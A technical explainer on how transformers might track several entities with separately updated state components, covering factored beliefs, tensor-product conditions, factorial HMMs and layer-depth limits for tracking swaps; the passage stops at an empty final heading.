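# Compositional State Representations in Neural Networks: Tracking Several Entities with Independently Updated Components

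## What does it mean for a network's state to have separately updated parts?

A compositional state representation is a record of a changing situation that a neural network keeps in parts, typically one for each person or object, so that an event involving one of them changes only its part. The alternative is a single record that has to change as a whole. Researchers study these representations mostly in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. These models read stories, program code and conversations in which many things change at different times, but the standard design has no component reserved for tracking any particular one.

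A small example shows the difference. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) generated short test stories from a simulated world of people, rooms and objects. In the simplest of their twenty tasks, each story describes people walking between rooms and is followed by a question. Here is one of the stories, with its state after each sentence written in two ways.

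| Sentence | One combined label | Mary's entry | John's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary went to the bathroom. | bathroom–unknown | bathroom | unknown |
| John moved to the hallway. | bathroom–hallway | bathroom | hallway |
| Mary travelled to the office. | office–hallway | office | hallway |

Both versions give the office as Mary's location, but they handle the last sentence differently. With separate entries, the rule is always to set Mary to "office". With combined labels, the rule depends on where John is, even though he has nothing to do with Mary's move. If he is in the hallway, bathroom–hallway becomes office–hallway; if he is in the kitchen, bathroom–kitchen becomes office–kitchen, and so on for every room. These labels show each person's location, but inside a network the combined state could be an arbitrary code, with "state 11" followed by "state 17" and nothing in common between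 the two to show that John stayed put. The stories typically have four actors and six locations, which makes 1,296 combined labels, compared with four separate entries with six possible values each.

### State, component, update

The *state* of a situation is what one must know about it at a given moment to answer questions about it or predict what comes next. The state therefore depends on which questions can be asked. If they concern only the present, Mary's visit to the bathroom is no longer part of the state by the end of the story. In another task from Weston and colleagues, the question is where an apple was before it was in the kitchen, so the state also includes past locations.

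*State tracking* means keeping the state current as new text arrives. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write it as

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the new input, $s_{t-1}$ the state before it and $f$ the rule that combines them. When the text leaves something open, as in a story where John is either in the classroom or the playground, the state becomes a *belief state*: the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the possible situations after reading so far. Mozer and colleagues print a guessing game that shows what happens without good tracking. Google's Gemini 3 (Fast), supposedly thinking of a number between 1 and 100, replied "lower" to guesses of 60 and 41 and then "higher" to 70. No number fits.

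A *component* is one part of the state, such as Mary's location. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) treats the state of the world as the union of its entities' states, so predicting the world's state means making one prediction per entity. An entity can also have several components. In the simulation behind the Mary and John stories, each person has a location, may be carrying things and may be hungry.

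An *asynchronous update* is a change to one component while the others stay as they are. Write $m$ for Mary's location and $j$ for John's, and the last sentence of the story gives

$$m_t = \text{office}, \qquad j_t = j_{t-1}.$$

There is no common clock. Mary can change rooms five times before John moves once.

A state can be divided into components in different ways, some much better than others. Suppose John picks up a football and walks to the kitchen. An entry for the football's location now has to change every time John's does, while an entry reading "carried by John" can stay as it is. The choice also matters in the task from *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), where a model must predict where each of a fixed set of objects ends up after a series of rearrangements. Suppose the objects in places 1 and 2 are swapped. With one entry per object, each new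 value depends only on that object's own old position. If the state instead has one entry per place, the same swap makes the new content of place 1 depend on the old content of place 2, so the entries no longer update separately.

Mozer and colleagues apply this idea to transformers under the name *state compositionality*. Most of their article is about a weakness of transformers. Each state that builds on the previous one has to sit in a deeper layer, and the model eventually runs out of layers. They then ask why transformers do so well regardless. Part of their answer is that the state need not be monolithic and can be split across embeddings, with each component updated asynchronously. For example, a model could track the changing locations of two entities by updating each one's variables independently. This four-sentence passage includes no experiment or citation, and they later say they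 hope future research will take compositional state representations into account. The passage is therefore best read as a claim about what the architecture permits, and whether trained models work this way is an empirical question.

### The machinery

A transformer receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector passes up through a stack of *layers*, and each layer adds something to it:

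$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention} + \text{MLP}.$$

*Attention* fetches information from the vectors at other positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately. The running sum $h$ is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but that layers read from and write to. Different layers can write to different *subspaces*, which are separate sets of directions within the vector, so that they don't interfere with one another. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

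Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The components for Mary and John can therefore lie along any direction, and there is no reason to expect a single neuron that represents Mary.

In a causal transformer, information flows only upwards through the layers and forwards through the text. If "bathroom" comes before "office", the vector at "bathroom" is already final when the model processes "office". The residual stream carries information up the layers at a single position, and only attention can move it to later positions.

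To find out what these vectors contain, researchers use *probes*. A probe is a small classifier, often just one matrix and a softmax, trained to predict a property from the activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). For example, one could take many stories with known answers, record the vector after the final full stop of each, and train a probe to predict which room Mary is in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such methods, that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the property. If Mary and John always walk together in the stories, for instance, a probe for Mary's location could be using John's instead.

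*Activation patching* tests whether particular activations have a causal effect on a model's output. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, continues the computation, and measures how much the output changes. If Mary is in the office in one story and in the garden in the other, copying the right activations from the garden run into the office run should change the answer from "office" to "garden".

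### Three ways to handle Mary and John

A transformer could keep everyone's location in one vector, in **separate directions**. The vector at the story's final full stop would then be roughly the sum of one piece for "Mary: office", one for "John: hallway", and whatever else the model needs there. If the two pieces lie in orthogonal subspaces, replacing Mary's piece changes nothing along John's directions, so a layer that reads John's location gets the same result as before. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) report this layout in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They call it a *factored representation*, as opposed to a *joint representation*, which has room for every combination of values and grows far faster as components are added. A drawback of the factored layout is that earlier vectors are final, so each new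 position that is to hold the full state needs its own copy of every component, including unchanged ones such as John's location.

When a model stores entities at **separate token positions**, no single vector holds the whole situation. Mary's location is stored at the words about Mary and John's at the words about John, and attention retrieves the one the model needs. This requires some way to match people to places. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model attaches the same abstract marker, a *binding ID*, to an entity and its attribute. To answer a question about the entity, the model looks in the context for the attribute with the matching marker. This account covers fixed facts. When people move, the model cannot overwrite an old entry such as "Mary: bathroom". Updating here means adding a new entry later in the context, which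 the lookup must favor over the old one.

A model may also have **no stored current state** at all. It can still consult the text, so it can work out the answer when the question comes. Mozer and colleagues describe this as turning a state-tracking problem into retrieval from the context window. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the pretrained language models it examined do something close to this. Those models read about objects going in and out of numbered boxes. They gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once it was clear which box the question was about, rather than updating a record of the boxes as they read.

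In the Mary and John example, it is hard to tell whether a model stores state at separate positions or stores no state, since each sentence gives the person's complete new location and the latest mention is the current value. The box task makes this easier to tell. In one example from Tang and colleagues, a peach starts in Box 1, a watch is put in, and an apple is then moved there from Box 0. No sentence lists all three objects. A model that stores the box's current contents must hold all three together somewhere before it is asked about them, while a model that doesn't store them combines the description, the "put" and the "move" only when asked.

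Mozer and colleagues' phrase "split across embeddings" is ambiguous between these arrangements. Elhage and colleagues note that "embedding" is a common name for the residual-stream vector at a token, which suggests separate positions. But Mozer and colleagues' example of two independently updated locations would fit separate directions equally well. A model could also combine the arrangements by keeping different people at different positions and using separate directions, within one position, for a person's location and what that person is carrying.

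### Independence, persistence, use

Correct answers cannot decide between these arrangements, because all of them can produce correct answers. Three tests on the activations do better.

Components are *independent* if changing one leaves the others unchanged. An experimenter can test this by patching in a new location for Mary and then asking about John. Feng and Steinhardt ran this kind of experiment on components stored at separate positions. They replaced the activations of one attribute with those of another, and the model then tied the entity to the replacement. The experimenter must choose the question carefully, because some correct answers depend on two components. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) includes a task in which the input gives a required count and a completed count, and the correct output is DONE only if they match. Changing either count can flip that output, even if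 the model stores them separately. Similarly, "Are Mary and John in the same room?" is a poor test of independence because the answer depends on both locations, so it is better to ask "Where is John?"

*Persistence* means that an entity keeps its value while the text does not mention it. The natural test is to put filler between the fact and the question. *Full-bandwidth transformer* presents a value of 0 or 1, followed by up to 256 lines of irrelevant updates. It also includes a version with several registers (named stores that each hold one value) that change independently, where the model must preserve the latest value of each. But a correct final answer is weak evidence of a stored state. Recurrent networks of the 1990s had great difficulty retaining a single bit across a long gap, but Mozer and colleagues call this entirely trivial for a transformer, which can look back at the line where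 the bit appeared. It would be stronger evidence if a probe could read John's location at a later position, before any question appears. When the model stores values at separate positions, they persist automatically because old vectors never change, but this means that outdated values, such as Mary's earlier location in the bathroom, persist too.

A component is *used* if the model's answers depend on it. A probe cannot establish this, for the reasons Barez and colleagues give, so the test needs an intervention. One option is to delete the directions a probe has found and see whether the answers get worse. A null result is only weak evidence against use, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Patching is more informative when it works. If replacing only Mary's supposed component changes the model's answer for Mary from "office" to "garden" while the answer for John remains "hallway",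 the experiment supports both use and independence.

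## When can a state be split without losing information?

A fully known state can always be split without losing information. "Mary is in the office and John is in the hallway" can be stored as one label or as two entries. If a reader doesn't know where either person is, and there are six rooms, the full belief state is a table of 36 probabilities, one for each pair of rooms. Keeping a separate list for each person takes only 12 entries, but the lists reproduce the table only if learning John's location would not change the probabilities for Mary's. Shai and colleagues work out which kinds of text keep beliefs uncorrelated in this way.

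### The belief as a vector

Their starting point is the *hidden Markov model* (HMM), a process with $d$ hidden states that emits one token per step. Each token $x$ has its own $d \times d$ matrix $T^{(x)}$. The entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the probability that the process, now in state $s$, emits $x$ and moves to $s'$. Multiplying these matrices gives the probability of any text:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_\ell)=\eta^{(\varnothing)}\,T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_\ell)}\,\mathbf{1}.$$

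Here $\eta^{(\varnothing)}$ is a row of starting probabilities and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, which adds up the result. Leaving out that last sum and rescaling instead gives the *predictive vector*:

$$\eta^{(x_{1:\ell})}=\frac{\eta^{(\varnothing)}T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_\ell)}}{\eta^{(\varnothing)}T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_\ell)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

For an HMM this is the belief state. Shai and colleagues use a two-state process as their smallest example. With both of its parameters set to one half, its matrices are

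$$T^{(0)}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\ \tfrac12&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad T^{(1)}=\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ 0&\tfrac12\end{bmatrix}.$$

Suppose the belief starts at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Observing a 1 changes it to $(\tfrac14,\tfrac12)$, which rescales to $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$. Observing a 0 instead would give $(1,0)$, because only the second state can emit a 0, and it always moves to the first state when it does. Two texts that lead to the same predictive vector give the same predictions about everything that follows, so the vector contains all the information needed for prediction.

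A *generalized* HMM uses the same formulas, but the individual entries don't have to be probabilities. They can be negative, as long as every text still gets a valid probability. Generalized HMMs can represent processes that no HMM with finitely many states can produce, including one that Shai and colleagues simulate with a single quantum bit and describe with a three-dimensional vector.

### The tensor-product condition

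Now let the hidden state have two components, with separate beliefs $a$ and $b$. Their *tensor product* $a \otimes b$ is the table whose entries are the products $a_i b_j$. A belief of this form is a *product state*, and it contains no correlation between the components. The tensor product of two matrices updates each component with its own matrix:

$$(a\otimes b)(A\otimes B)=aA\otimes bB.$$

Shai and colleagues call a process *conditionally independent* if the matrix of every token has this form,

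$$T^{(x)}=\bigotimes_{n=1}^{N}T_n^{(x)}.$$

The condition allows a single token to change all the components at once, but it rules out any update to one component that depends on the hidden value of another.

If the belief is a product state before a token of this kind, it is a product state afterwards. The rule above shows this except for the rescaling, and that causes no trouble, because the entries of a table of products add up to the product of the separate totals. Rescaling the whole table is therefore the same as rescaling each part:

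$$\eta_n \;\mapsto\; \frac{\eta_n T_n^{(x)}}{\eta_n T_n^{(x)}\mathbf{1}_n}.$$

A belief that starts as a product state thus remains one for the whole text.

A product state can be stored using far fewer numbers than the full table. Summing the table over all the other components gives each component's *marginal*, the list of probabilities for that component alone. The factored representation puts each marginal in its own orthogonal subspace, forming the *direct sum* $\eta_1\oplus\dots\oplus\eta_N$. The map from the table to this representation is linear, and multiplying the marginals reverses it for product states. Other states can't be recovered from their marginals, because infinitely many different tables have the same marginals.

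A list of $d$ probabilities that add up to 1 has $d-1$ free numbers. The joint representation therefore needs $\prod_n d_n - 1$ dimensions, and the factored one needs $\sum_n (d_n-1)$.

| Components | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with three states | 8 | 4 |
| 5 with three states | 242 | 10 |
| 10 with three states | 59,048 | 20 |
| $N$ with three states | $3^N-1$ | $2N$ |
| 4 people, 6 rooms each | 1,295 | 20 |

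With ten three-state components, the joint version is already too big for a residual stream of tens of thousands of numbers.

The joint version still takes up all $\prod_n d_n-1$ dimensions in general when all the beliefs are product states. Product states have few free numbers, but they lie on a curved surface that spreads across all those dimensions. For two components with two values each, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of their first values, one entry of the joint table is $pq$. This is not a linear function of $p$ and $q$, so the surface doesn't fit in a plane and takes up three dimensions instead of two. Shai and colleagues could therefore tell the two representations apart in trained transformers by counting dimensions.

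Some answers are harder to read from the factored version. The joint table has a single entry for the probability that Mary and John are both in the kitchen, but a layer that has only $p$ and $q$ must multiply them to get it, which no linear readout can do.

### Events that involve one entity

For an asynchronous update, the matrix has an especially simple form. A sentence $x$ that concerns only entity $i$ acts as $T_i^{(x)}$ on that entity's component and as the identity matrix $I$, which changes nothing, on all the others:

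$$T^{(x)}=I\otimes\cdots\otimes T_i^{(x)}\otimes\cdots\otimes I.$$

This is a tensor product, so the split is exact. The identities also add something new. If $A$ is the update for a sentence about Mary and $B$ the update for one about John, then

$$(A\otimes I)(I\otimes B)=A\otimes B=(I\otimes B)(A\otimes I).$$

Swapping neighboring sentences about different people therefore doesn't change the final belief. Repeated swaps can rearrange any story so that all of Mary's sentences come first and all of John's follow, with each person's sentences in their original order. The order of one person's sentences does matter, because "Mary went to the bathroom" and "Mary travelled to the office" leave her in different rooms depending on which comes last. With each person's order fixed, five sentences about Mary and five about John can be interleaved in 252 ways, all of which lead to the same final belief.

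Using the identity matrix for John assumes that he stays put while the story is about Mary, and that the narrator's choice to write about Mary reveals nothing about where he is. If people also move without the story reporting it, a drift matrix $D$ replaces $I$. The split remains exact, since $A\otimes D$ is still a tensor product, but the order of sentences about different people now matters, because drifting and then moving to the hallway differs from moving to the hallway and then drifting. The second assumption fails if, for example, the narrator turns to Mary mostly when John is asleep, since every sentence about her then makes it more likely that he is in the bedroom.

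A sentence about two people can make their locations dependent. Suppose Mary is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the garden, and the next sentence is "John followed Mary." They are now either both in the kitchen or both in the garden, with probability 1/2 each. Separate lists for Mary and John would give each of the four combinations probability 1/4. The matrix for "Mary and John swapped places" is not a tensor product, but it turns $a\otimes b$ into $b\otimes a$, which is still a product state. The tensor-product condition is therefore sufficient for a belief to stay split, but not necessary.

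### An example of failure

Suppose two people are each in the kitchen or the garden, independently and with equal probability, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. The sentence "At least one of them is in the kitchen" excludes one combination and leaves the other three equally likely. Each person is now in the kitchen with probability 2/3, and multiplying these marginal probabilities gives the last column.

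| Mary | John | True belief | Product of marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | kitchen | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| kitchen | garden | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| garden | kitchen | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| garden | garden | 0 | 1/9 |

The factored version gives a probability of 1/9 to a case that the text has excluded. *Relative entropy*, the average number of extra bits it costs to use the wrong probabilities in place of the right ones, measures the loss:

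$$\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac{1/3}{4/9}+2\cdot\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac{1/3}{2/9}\approx 0.25 \text{ bits}.$$

Shai and colleagues show that the product of the marginals is the closest product state by this measure, so no other pair of separate beliefs would do better.

The problem is that the sentence's matrix multiplies the garden–garden entry of the table by 0 and the other three entries by 1. A tensor product could produce that 0 only by giving "garden" a weight of 0 for Mary or for John, which would also delete a combination that is still possible.

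The loss matters if the next sentence is "John is in the garden", because Mary must then be in the kitchen. A reader with the joint table can infer this, while a reader with two separate lists updates only John's and leaves Mary's probability of being in the kitchen at 2/3. If the next sentence is instead "Mary went to the office", the separate lists are correct again. Her location is now certain, so it can't be correlated with John's, and the probability that John is in the kitchen is still 2/3.

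### Dependencies that still allow an exact split

Components need not be independent of one another in every sense. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, study *transducers*, which are HMMs that also receive an input at each step. Suppose one transducer turns inputs $x$ into outputs $y$, and a second receives both $x$ and $y$ and produces $z$. The matrix for the pair is

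$$V^{(yz|x)}=T^{(y|x)}\otimes U^{(z|xy)}.$$

The second transducer depends on the first, but only through $y$. An observer who has seen $y$ knows which matrix to use for each part, so this is still a tensor product.

For example, suppose a doorbell rings whenever Mary comes home, and John tends to go to the hallway when he hears it. Someone reading a log of the doorbell and John's movements can keep separate beliefs about the two people, even though John's behavior depends on Mary's. If John instead reacts to Mary herself and the log doesn't record her arrival, the beliefs become correlated.

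The formula extends to chains, in which each component depends on the outputs of those before it, and to any other *directed acyclic graph*, meaning a network of one-way influences without loops. One of Boyd and colleagues' examples is an agent moving on a grid. Its horizontal and vertical positions are separate components, so "left" changes only the horizontal one. A third component receives both positions as outputs and calculates rewards from them. Boyd and colleagues also prove that if each component is the smallest possible predictor of its own output, their combination is the smallest possible predictor of the whole process, so an undivided record of that process would have to distinguish just as many situations.

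An exact split also requires an uncorrelated starting belief. Shai and colleagues point out that the long-run distribution of the hidden states in a dependent chain is usually correlated. An observer who begins with that distribution therefore does not begin in a product state. Their example avoids this by starting from an uncorrelated belief.

A state is harder to split when its parts affect each other in a loop. Boyd and colleagues describe an imaginary solar-powered rover on Mars with a position, a battery, an internal temperature and the weather around it. They look for the smallest group of outputs and hidden variables whose past affects its future only through its current hidden state, given the inputs from everything else. They split that group off and repeat. The position separates first, because the camera images depend on the motor commands only through where the rover is. The weather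 also separates, since nothing the rover does affects it. The best available split keeps the battery and the temperature together as one component, because the battery's efficiency depends on the temperature and the heater needs power from the battery. Boyd and colleagues ran no experiments and leave networks with feedback to future work. Their test also requires probabilities over long histories, which are often impractical to compute.

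### Factored approximations before transformers

Researchers in the 1990s often knew the components already, but the exact belief was too big to compute, so they deliberately factored it and accepted some error.

Ghahramani and Jordan (1997), in *Factorial Hidden Markov Models*, replaced the single hidden state of an HMM with $M$ separate chains of $K$ values each. To carry 30 bits of information about the past, an ordinary HMM needs $2^{30}$ states, about a billion, while a factorial HMM needs 30 binary variables. The chains evolve independently, but each observation depends on all of them, so beliefs about the chains become correlated. If two chains each contribute 0 or 1 to a sum and the observed sum is 1, exactly one of them contributed 1, but the observer can't tell which. Exact inference takes time proportional to $K^{M+1}$ at every step.

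One of their remedies was to fit a fully factored belief to each sequence. They minimized relative entropy in the opposite direction, from the approximation to the truth, which is infinite if the approximation gives any probability to an impossible case. In the kitchen example, their criterion would put one person in the kitchen with certainty and leave the other at 50–50, with a relative entropy of about 0.58 bits. This rules out the impossible case, but it also assigns probability 1 to something that doesn't follow from the text.

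Rimella and Whiteley (2019), in *Exploiting locality in high-dimensional Factorial Hidden Markov models*, point out that correcting a factored belief with a new observation generally leaves it no longer factored, even though predicting the next state keeps it factored. Computing the exact marginals after the correction would take exponential time. Their method therefore updates each group of components using only the parts of the observation that are close to it in a network, such as nearby stations in their study of passengers on the London Underground. Under conditions that limit how strongly the components interact, their error bound need not get worse as the number of components grows.

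In *factored Markov decision processes*, an agent sees the state and chooses actions. The running example in Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, is an administrator who looks after a ring of computers and can reboot one per step. Rebooting a machine changes only that machine's transition rule. The others follow their usual rule, under which a working machine keeps working with probability 0.95 if its neighbor works and 0.475 if its neighbor has failed. Since the administrator can see every machine, splitting the state loses no information. But the *value function*, the total future reward to expect from each state, doesn't have the same structure as the process, as Koller and Parr (2000) note in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, because a failure at one machine eventually affects machines all around the ring. Guestrin and colleagues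 approximated the value function with a weighted sum of functions that each depend on a few machines, and handled problems with more than $10^{40}$ states.

All these approximations raise the worry that small errors will pile up over a long sequence. Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, proved that in a sufficiently random process they don't. Their method updates a factored belief exactly for one step, which usually makes it correlated, and then replaces it with the product of its marginals. The proof depends on the *mixing rate* $\gamma$. For any two current states, compare the probabilities of where the process goes next and add up the overlap; $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap over all pairs. Each step of the process shrinks the relative entropy between the true and the approximate belief by a factor of at least $1-\gamma$. If each replacement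 adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the expected total is at most

$$\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon+\cdots=\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

Old errors fade as new ones arrive. Boyen and Koller tested this on a model of freeway traffic with ten state variables. Splitting the variables into two weakly connected groups of five made inference about 15 times faster, with an average error of 0.0006. A split into groups of three, three and four that ignored the model's structure had an average error of 0.13. Their theoretical bound on the error was very loose. For the split into two groups of five, they calculated a mixing rate of about $4\times10^{-8}$, so the bound allowed an error 25 million times as large as that of a single step.

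For stories about Mary and John, the bound gives no guarantee. If John stays put until the text mentions him, "hallway" leads only to "hallway" and "kitchen" only to "kitchen". These outcomes don't overlap, so $\gamma=0$ and $\varepsilon/\gamma$ is infinite. This doesn't matter if every sentence names someone's new room, because a factored belief then makes no error. But after a sentence like "At least one of them is in the kitchen", the factored belief is missing 0.25 bits, and sentences about other people don't restore them. The error lasts until a sentence determines where Mary or John is.

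## Does separate updating make tracking easier for a transformer?

Even when a split loses no information, a transformer still has to compute each component within a limited number of layers. Mozer and colleagues base their criticism of the architecture on this limit. Suppose a model computes the state after the first sentence, $s_1$, in layer 1. The next state, $s_2$, depends on $s_1$ and the second sentence. Since nothing in a transformer flows from a higher layer to a lower one, $s_2$ must be computed in layer 2 or above, $s_3$ in layer 3 or above, and so on. At one layer per update, a model with 32 layers can follow at most 32 updates.

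A transformer can lose track of state even before it runs out of layers. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. A model may represent "bank" as a river bank only in its deeper layers, where the shallow layers at later words can't access it. When the user then asked about an ATM, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that Fred would very likely find one there. Running the same layers several times, as *looped transformers* do, adds depth but doesn't solve this problem. Writing the state out as text does, because the text re-enters the model at the bottom layer, but Mozer and colleagues consider this a wasteful way to track everyday facts.

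Tracking each entity separately shortens the longest chain of updates that depend on one another. Mary's location doesn't depend on John's, so a transformer can update both in the same layers. In a story with 60 sentences, 15 about each of four people, the longest chain has 15 updates instead of 60. However, this argument holds only if the model must carry out the updates in a chain one at a time. Often it can combine them or skip most of them, and then the number of layers it needs depends mainly on what the updates do.

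| Update | What the current value depends on | Layers needed as the text gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| Mary went to the garden. | the latest sentence that moves Mary | fixed |
| Mary moved two rooms clockwise. | the sum of all Mary's moves | fixed |
| John, carrying the football, went to the kitchen. | who has the football, then where he is | fixed for a fixed number of links |
| The cups in places 2 and 5 were swapped (five or more cups). | all the swaps, in order | grows with the logarithm of the length |

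### Overwriting and counting

"Mary went to the garden" sets Mary's location regardless of where she was before, so with separate entries the model doesn't have to follow a chain of earlier updates. An attention head has to find the latest sentence that moves Mary and copy the room from it, which takes no more layers after 500 sentences than after five. With a combined label for two entities' locations, such as garden–hallway, each label would depend on the previous one, because half of it carries over.

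Finding the latest sentence is hard because the attention head must distinguish recent positions from older ones in text of any length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that one layer is enough if attention goes only to the best match and numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text length. With a fixed number of bits and ordinary softmax attention, transformers can handle values that are written once and never changed. Whether they can handle any overwriting depends on how the arithmetic rounds.

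With relative moves, the old location matters again. Imagine $k$ rooms in a circle and sentences like "Mary moved two rooms clockwise." If she starts in room $m_0$ and her moves are $d_1,\dots,d_n$, then

$$m_n = (m_0 + d_1 + \dots + d_n) \bmod k.$$

A transformer doesn't have to follow this chain of $n$ updates step by step, because attention can sum over many positions at once and an MLP can take the remainder modulo $k$. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single layer can do this for $k=2$, where the task is to tell whether a count is odd or even. Tracking four people takes four such counters, which can run in parallel because they never interact.

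Rooms in a row are slightly different, because someone at the end of the row can't go any further. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for any number of rooms. Being up against a wall works like an overwrite, so their construction finds the last time the person was at a wall and counts from there. In models they trained on this task, some attention heads picked out the moments when the person was at a wall.

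### Carried objects

If John is carrying a football, finding the football takes two lookups, one for the person who has it and one for his location. The number stays at two no matter how often the football changes hands or John changes rooms, because each change overwrites the previous value. Nesting adds lookups, so finding a key in a box in a bag that Mary is holding takes four, which return the box, the bag, Mary and the room.

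Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, work out how many layers such chains need. They draw a graph with one node for every value that an entity takes and an arrow from each value to those computed from it. If the longest path has $n$ arrows, the task needs at least

$$\lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$$

attention layers. The logarithm comes from doubling. While one position looks up the box's container, another can look up the bag's holder, and the next layer joins the two results. In their own example, an apple starts in box A, the contents of A go into B, a book goes into A, and the contents of B go back into A. The longest path has two arrows, so the minimum is two layers.

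Fagnou and colleagues tested the bound on sequences of 128 numbers in 16 blocks, where each number pointed to a position in the block before it. The longest chain had 15 links, which should take four layers. Accuracy was 50% with one layer, 78% with two, 91% with three, and 100% with four or five. They also changed the attention layer to sum over paths of every length through the graph, and one such layer solved the task.

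The bound assumes that a layer can connect two values only if there is a direct arrow between them. That is reasonable for lookups but not for the counters above. A hundred moves make a path of a hundred arrows, but one attention layer can add up all the moves.

Putting the football down is a different kind of event from carrying it, because the football's location becomes a copy of John's at that moment. Each copy changes only one entry, but several copies can produce a swap. If Sandra goes to where Mary is, then Mary goes to where John is, and then John goes to where Sandra is, Mary and John have swapped places. Changing one component at a time is therefore not enough. The new value also has to be independent of the other components, or ordinary sentences can add up to arbitrary rearrangements.

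### Which updates break down into simple parts

Overwritable memory and counters that wrap around are basic parts of a much larger class of problems. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that memory units, counters modulo a prime number, and certain groups of rearrangements that can't be broken into smaller groups can be combined to reproduce any system with finitely many states. The parts form a *cascade*, in which each part can depend on earlier parts but not on later ones.

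Liu and colleagues applied this theorem to transformers. They call a solution a *shortcut* if it uses far fewer layers than there are updates. Systems that need only memory units and counters are *solvable*, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers can track their state over a text of any length. However, the MLPs that compute remainders have to get wider as the text gets longer, and the number of layers guaranteed to be enough grows roughly with the square of the number of states. This growth in layers favors separate components, since one person has far fewer states than four people together. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* removes the need for wider MLPs for an idealized form of attention, with an eight-layer counter that works at every length.

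The group of shuffles of three cups is solvable, and an appendix to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* gives its decomposition. Any order of three cups is a rotation by zero, one or two places, possibly combined with a single swap. One part of the cascade records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. The other counts rotations modulo 3, and the first part determines whether it counts forwards or backwards. The state therefore splits into two parts, neither of which is the location of a cup.

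With five cups the decomposition cannot be completed, because the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce form a group called $A_5$, which no cascade of counters and memory units can reproduce.

### Why splitting doesn't help with swaps

Entries can still update separately when a story contains swaps. If the swaps name places, this works with one entry per object. If they name people ("Mary and John swap seats"), it works with one entry per seat. Both choices fail only when the story contains both kinds of sentence.

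Tracking a single entry is already as hard as tracking all of them. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following one object among $k$ shuffled places is *NC¹-complete* for any fixed $k$ of five or more. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and a complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Transformers with a fixed number of layers stay within TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with gates that count their active inputs. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, though nobody has proved it. If it is, then by Liu and colleagues' theorem, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can track five shuffled objects through texts of every length.

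The same limit applies to some more familiar tasks. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) connects rearrangements to tracking chess moves in certain notations, evaluating code and following entities in a long narrative. It also shows that several recurrent architectures designed to track state better, including Mamba, have much the same limits as transformers.

### A sequence of swaps, step by step

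A transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the length can track five objects, because rearrangements are *associative*: one can combine swaps 3 and 4 before knowing what swaps 1 and 2 did. The method that uses this is an *associative scan*. Take five objects A to E in places 1 to 5, and swap the following pairs of places in turn:

1–2, 2–3, 4–5, 1–4, 3–5, 2–3, 1–5, 2–5.

A block of swaps can be written as five digits that show, in order, where the items that started in places 1 to 5 end up. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 is written as 21345. Each layer joins neighboring blocks.

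| Layer | Swaps in each block | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 31245, 42351, 13542, 25341 |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | 34251, 23145 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 14352 |

The first digit of the last row is the final place of the object that starts in place 1. The first four swaps take that object to place 3, and the next four take whatever is in place 3 to place 1, so the digit is 1. The other digits work the same way. The final order is A, E, C, B, D, and finding it took three layers instead of eight.

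In a causal transformer, every position combines the swaps leading up to it. The vector at the eighth swap covers swaps 7–8 after layer 1 and swaps 5–8 after layer 2. Layer 3 then adds the block for swaps 1–4, which it reads from the position of the fourth swap. Until that last layer, the vector contains a rule for turning an earlier state into a later one, not the state itself.

For the same reason, following only object B doesn't help. The block for swaps 5–8 has to be computed before B's place at the start of swap 5 is known. B could be in any of the five places, so the block needs all five digits, just as it would for tracking every object.

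### How many layers the scan takes

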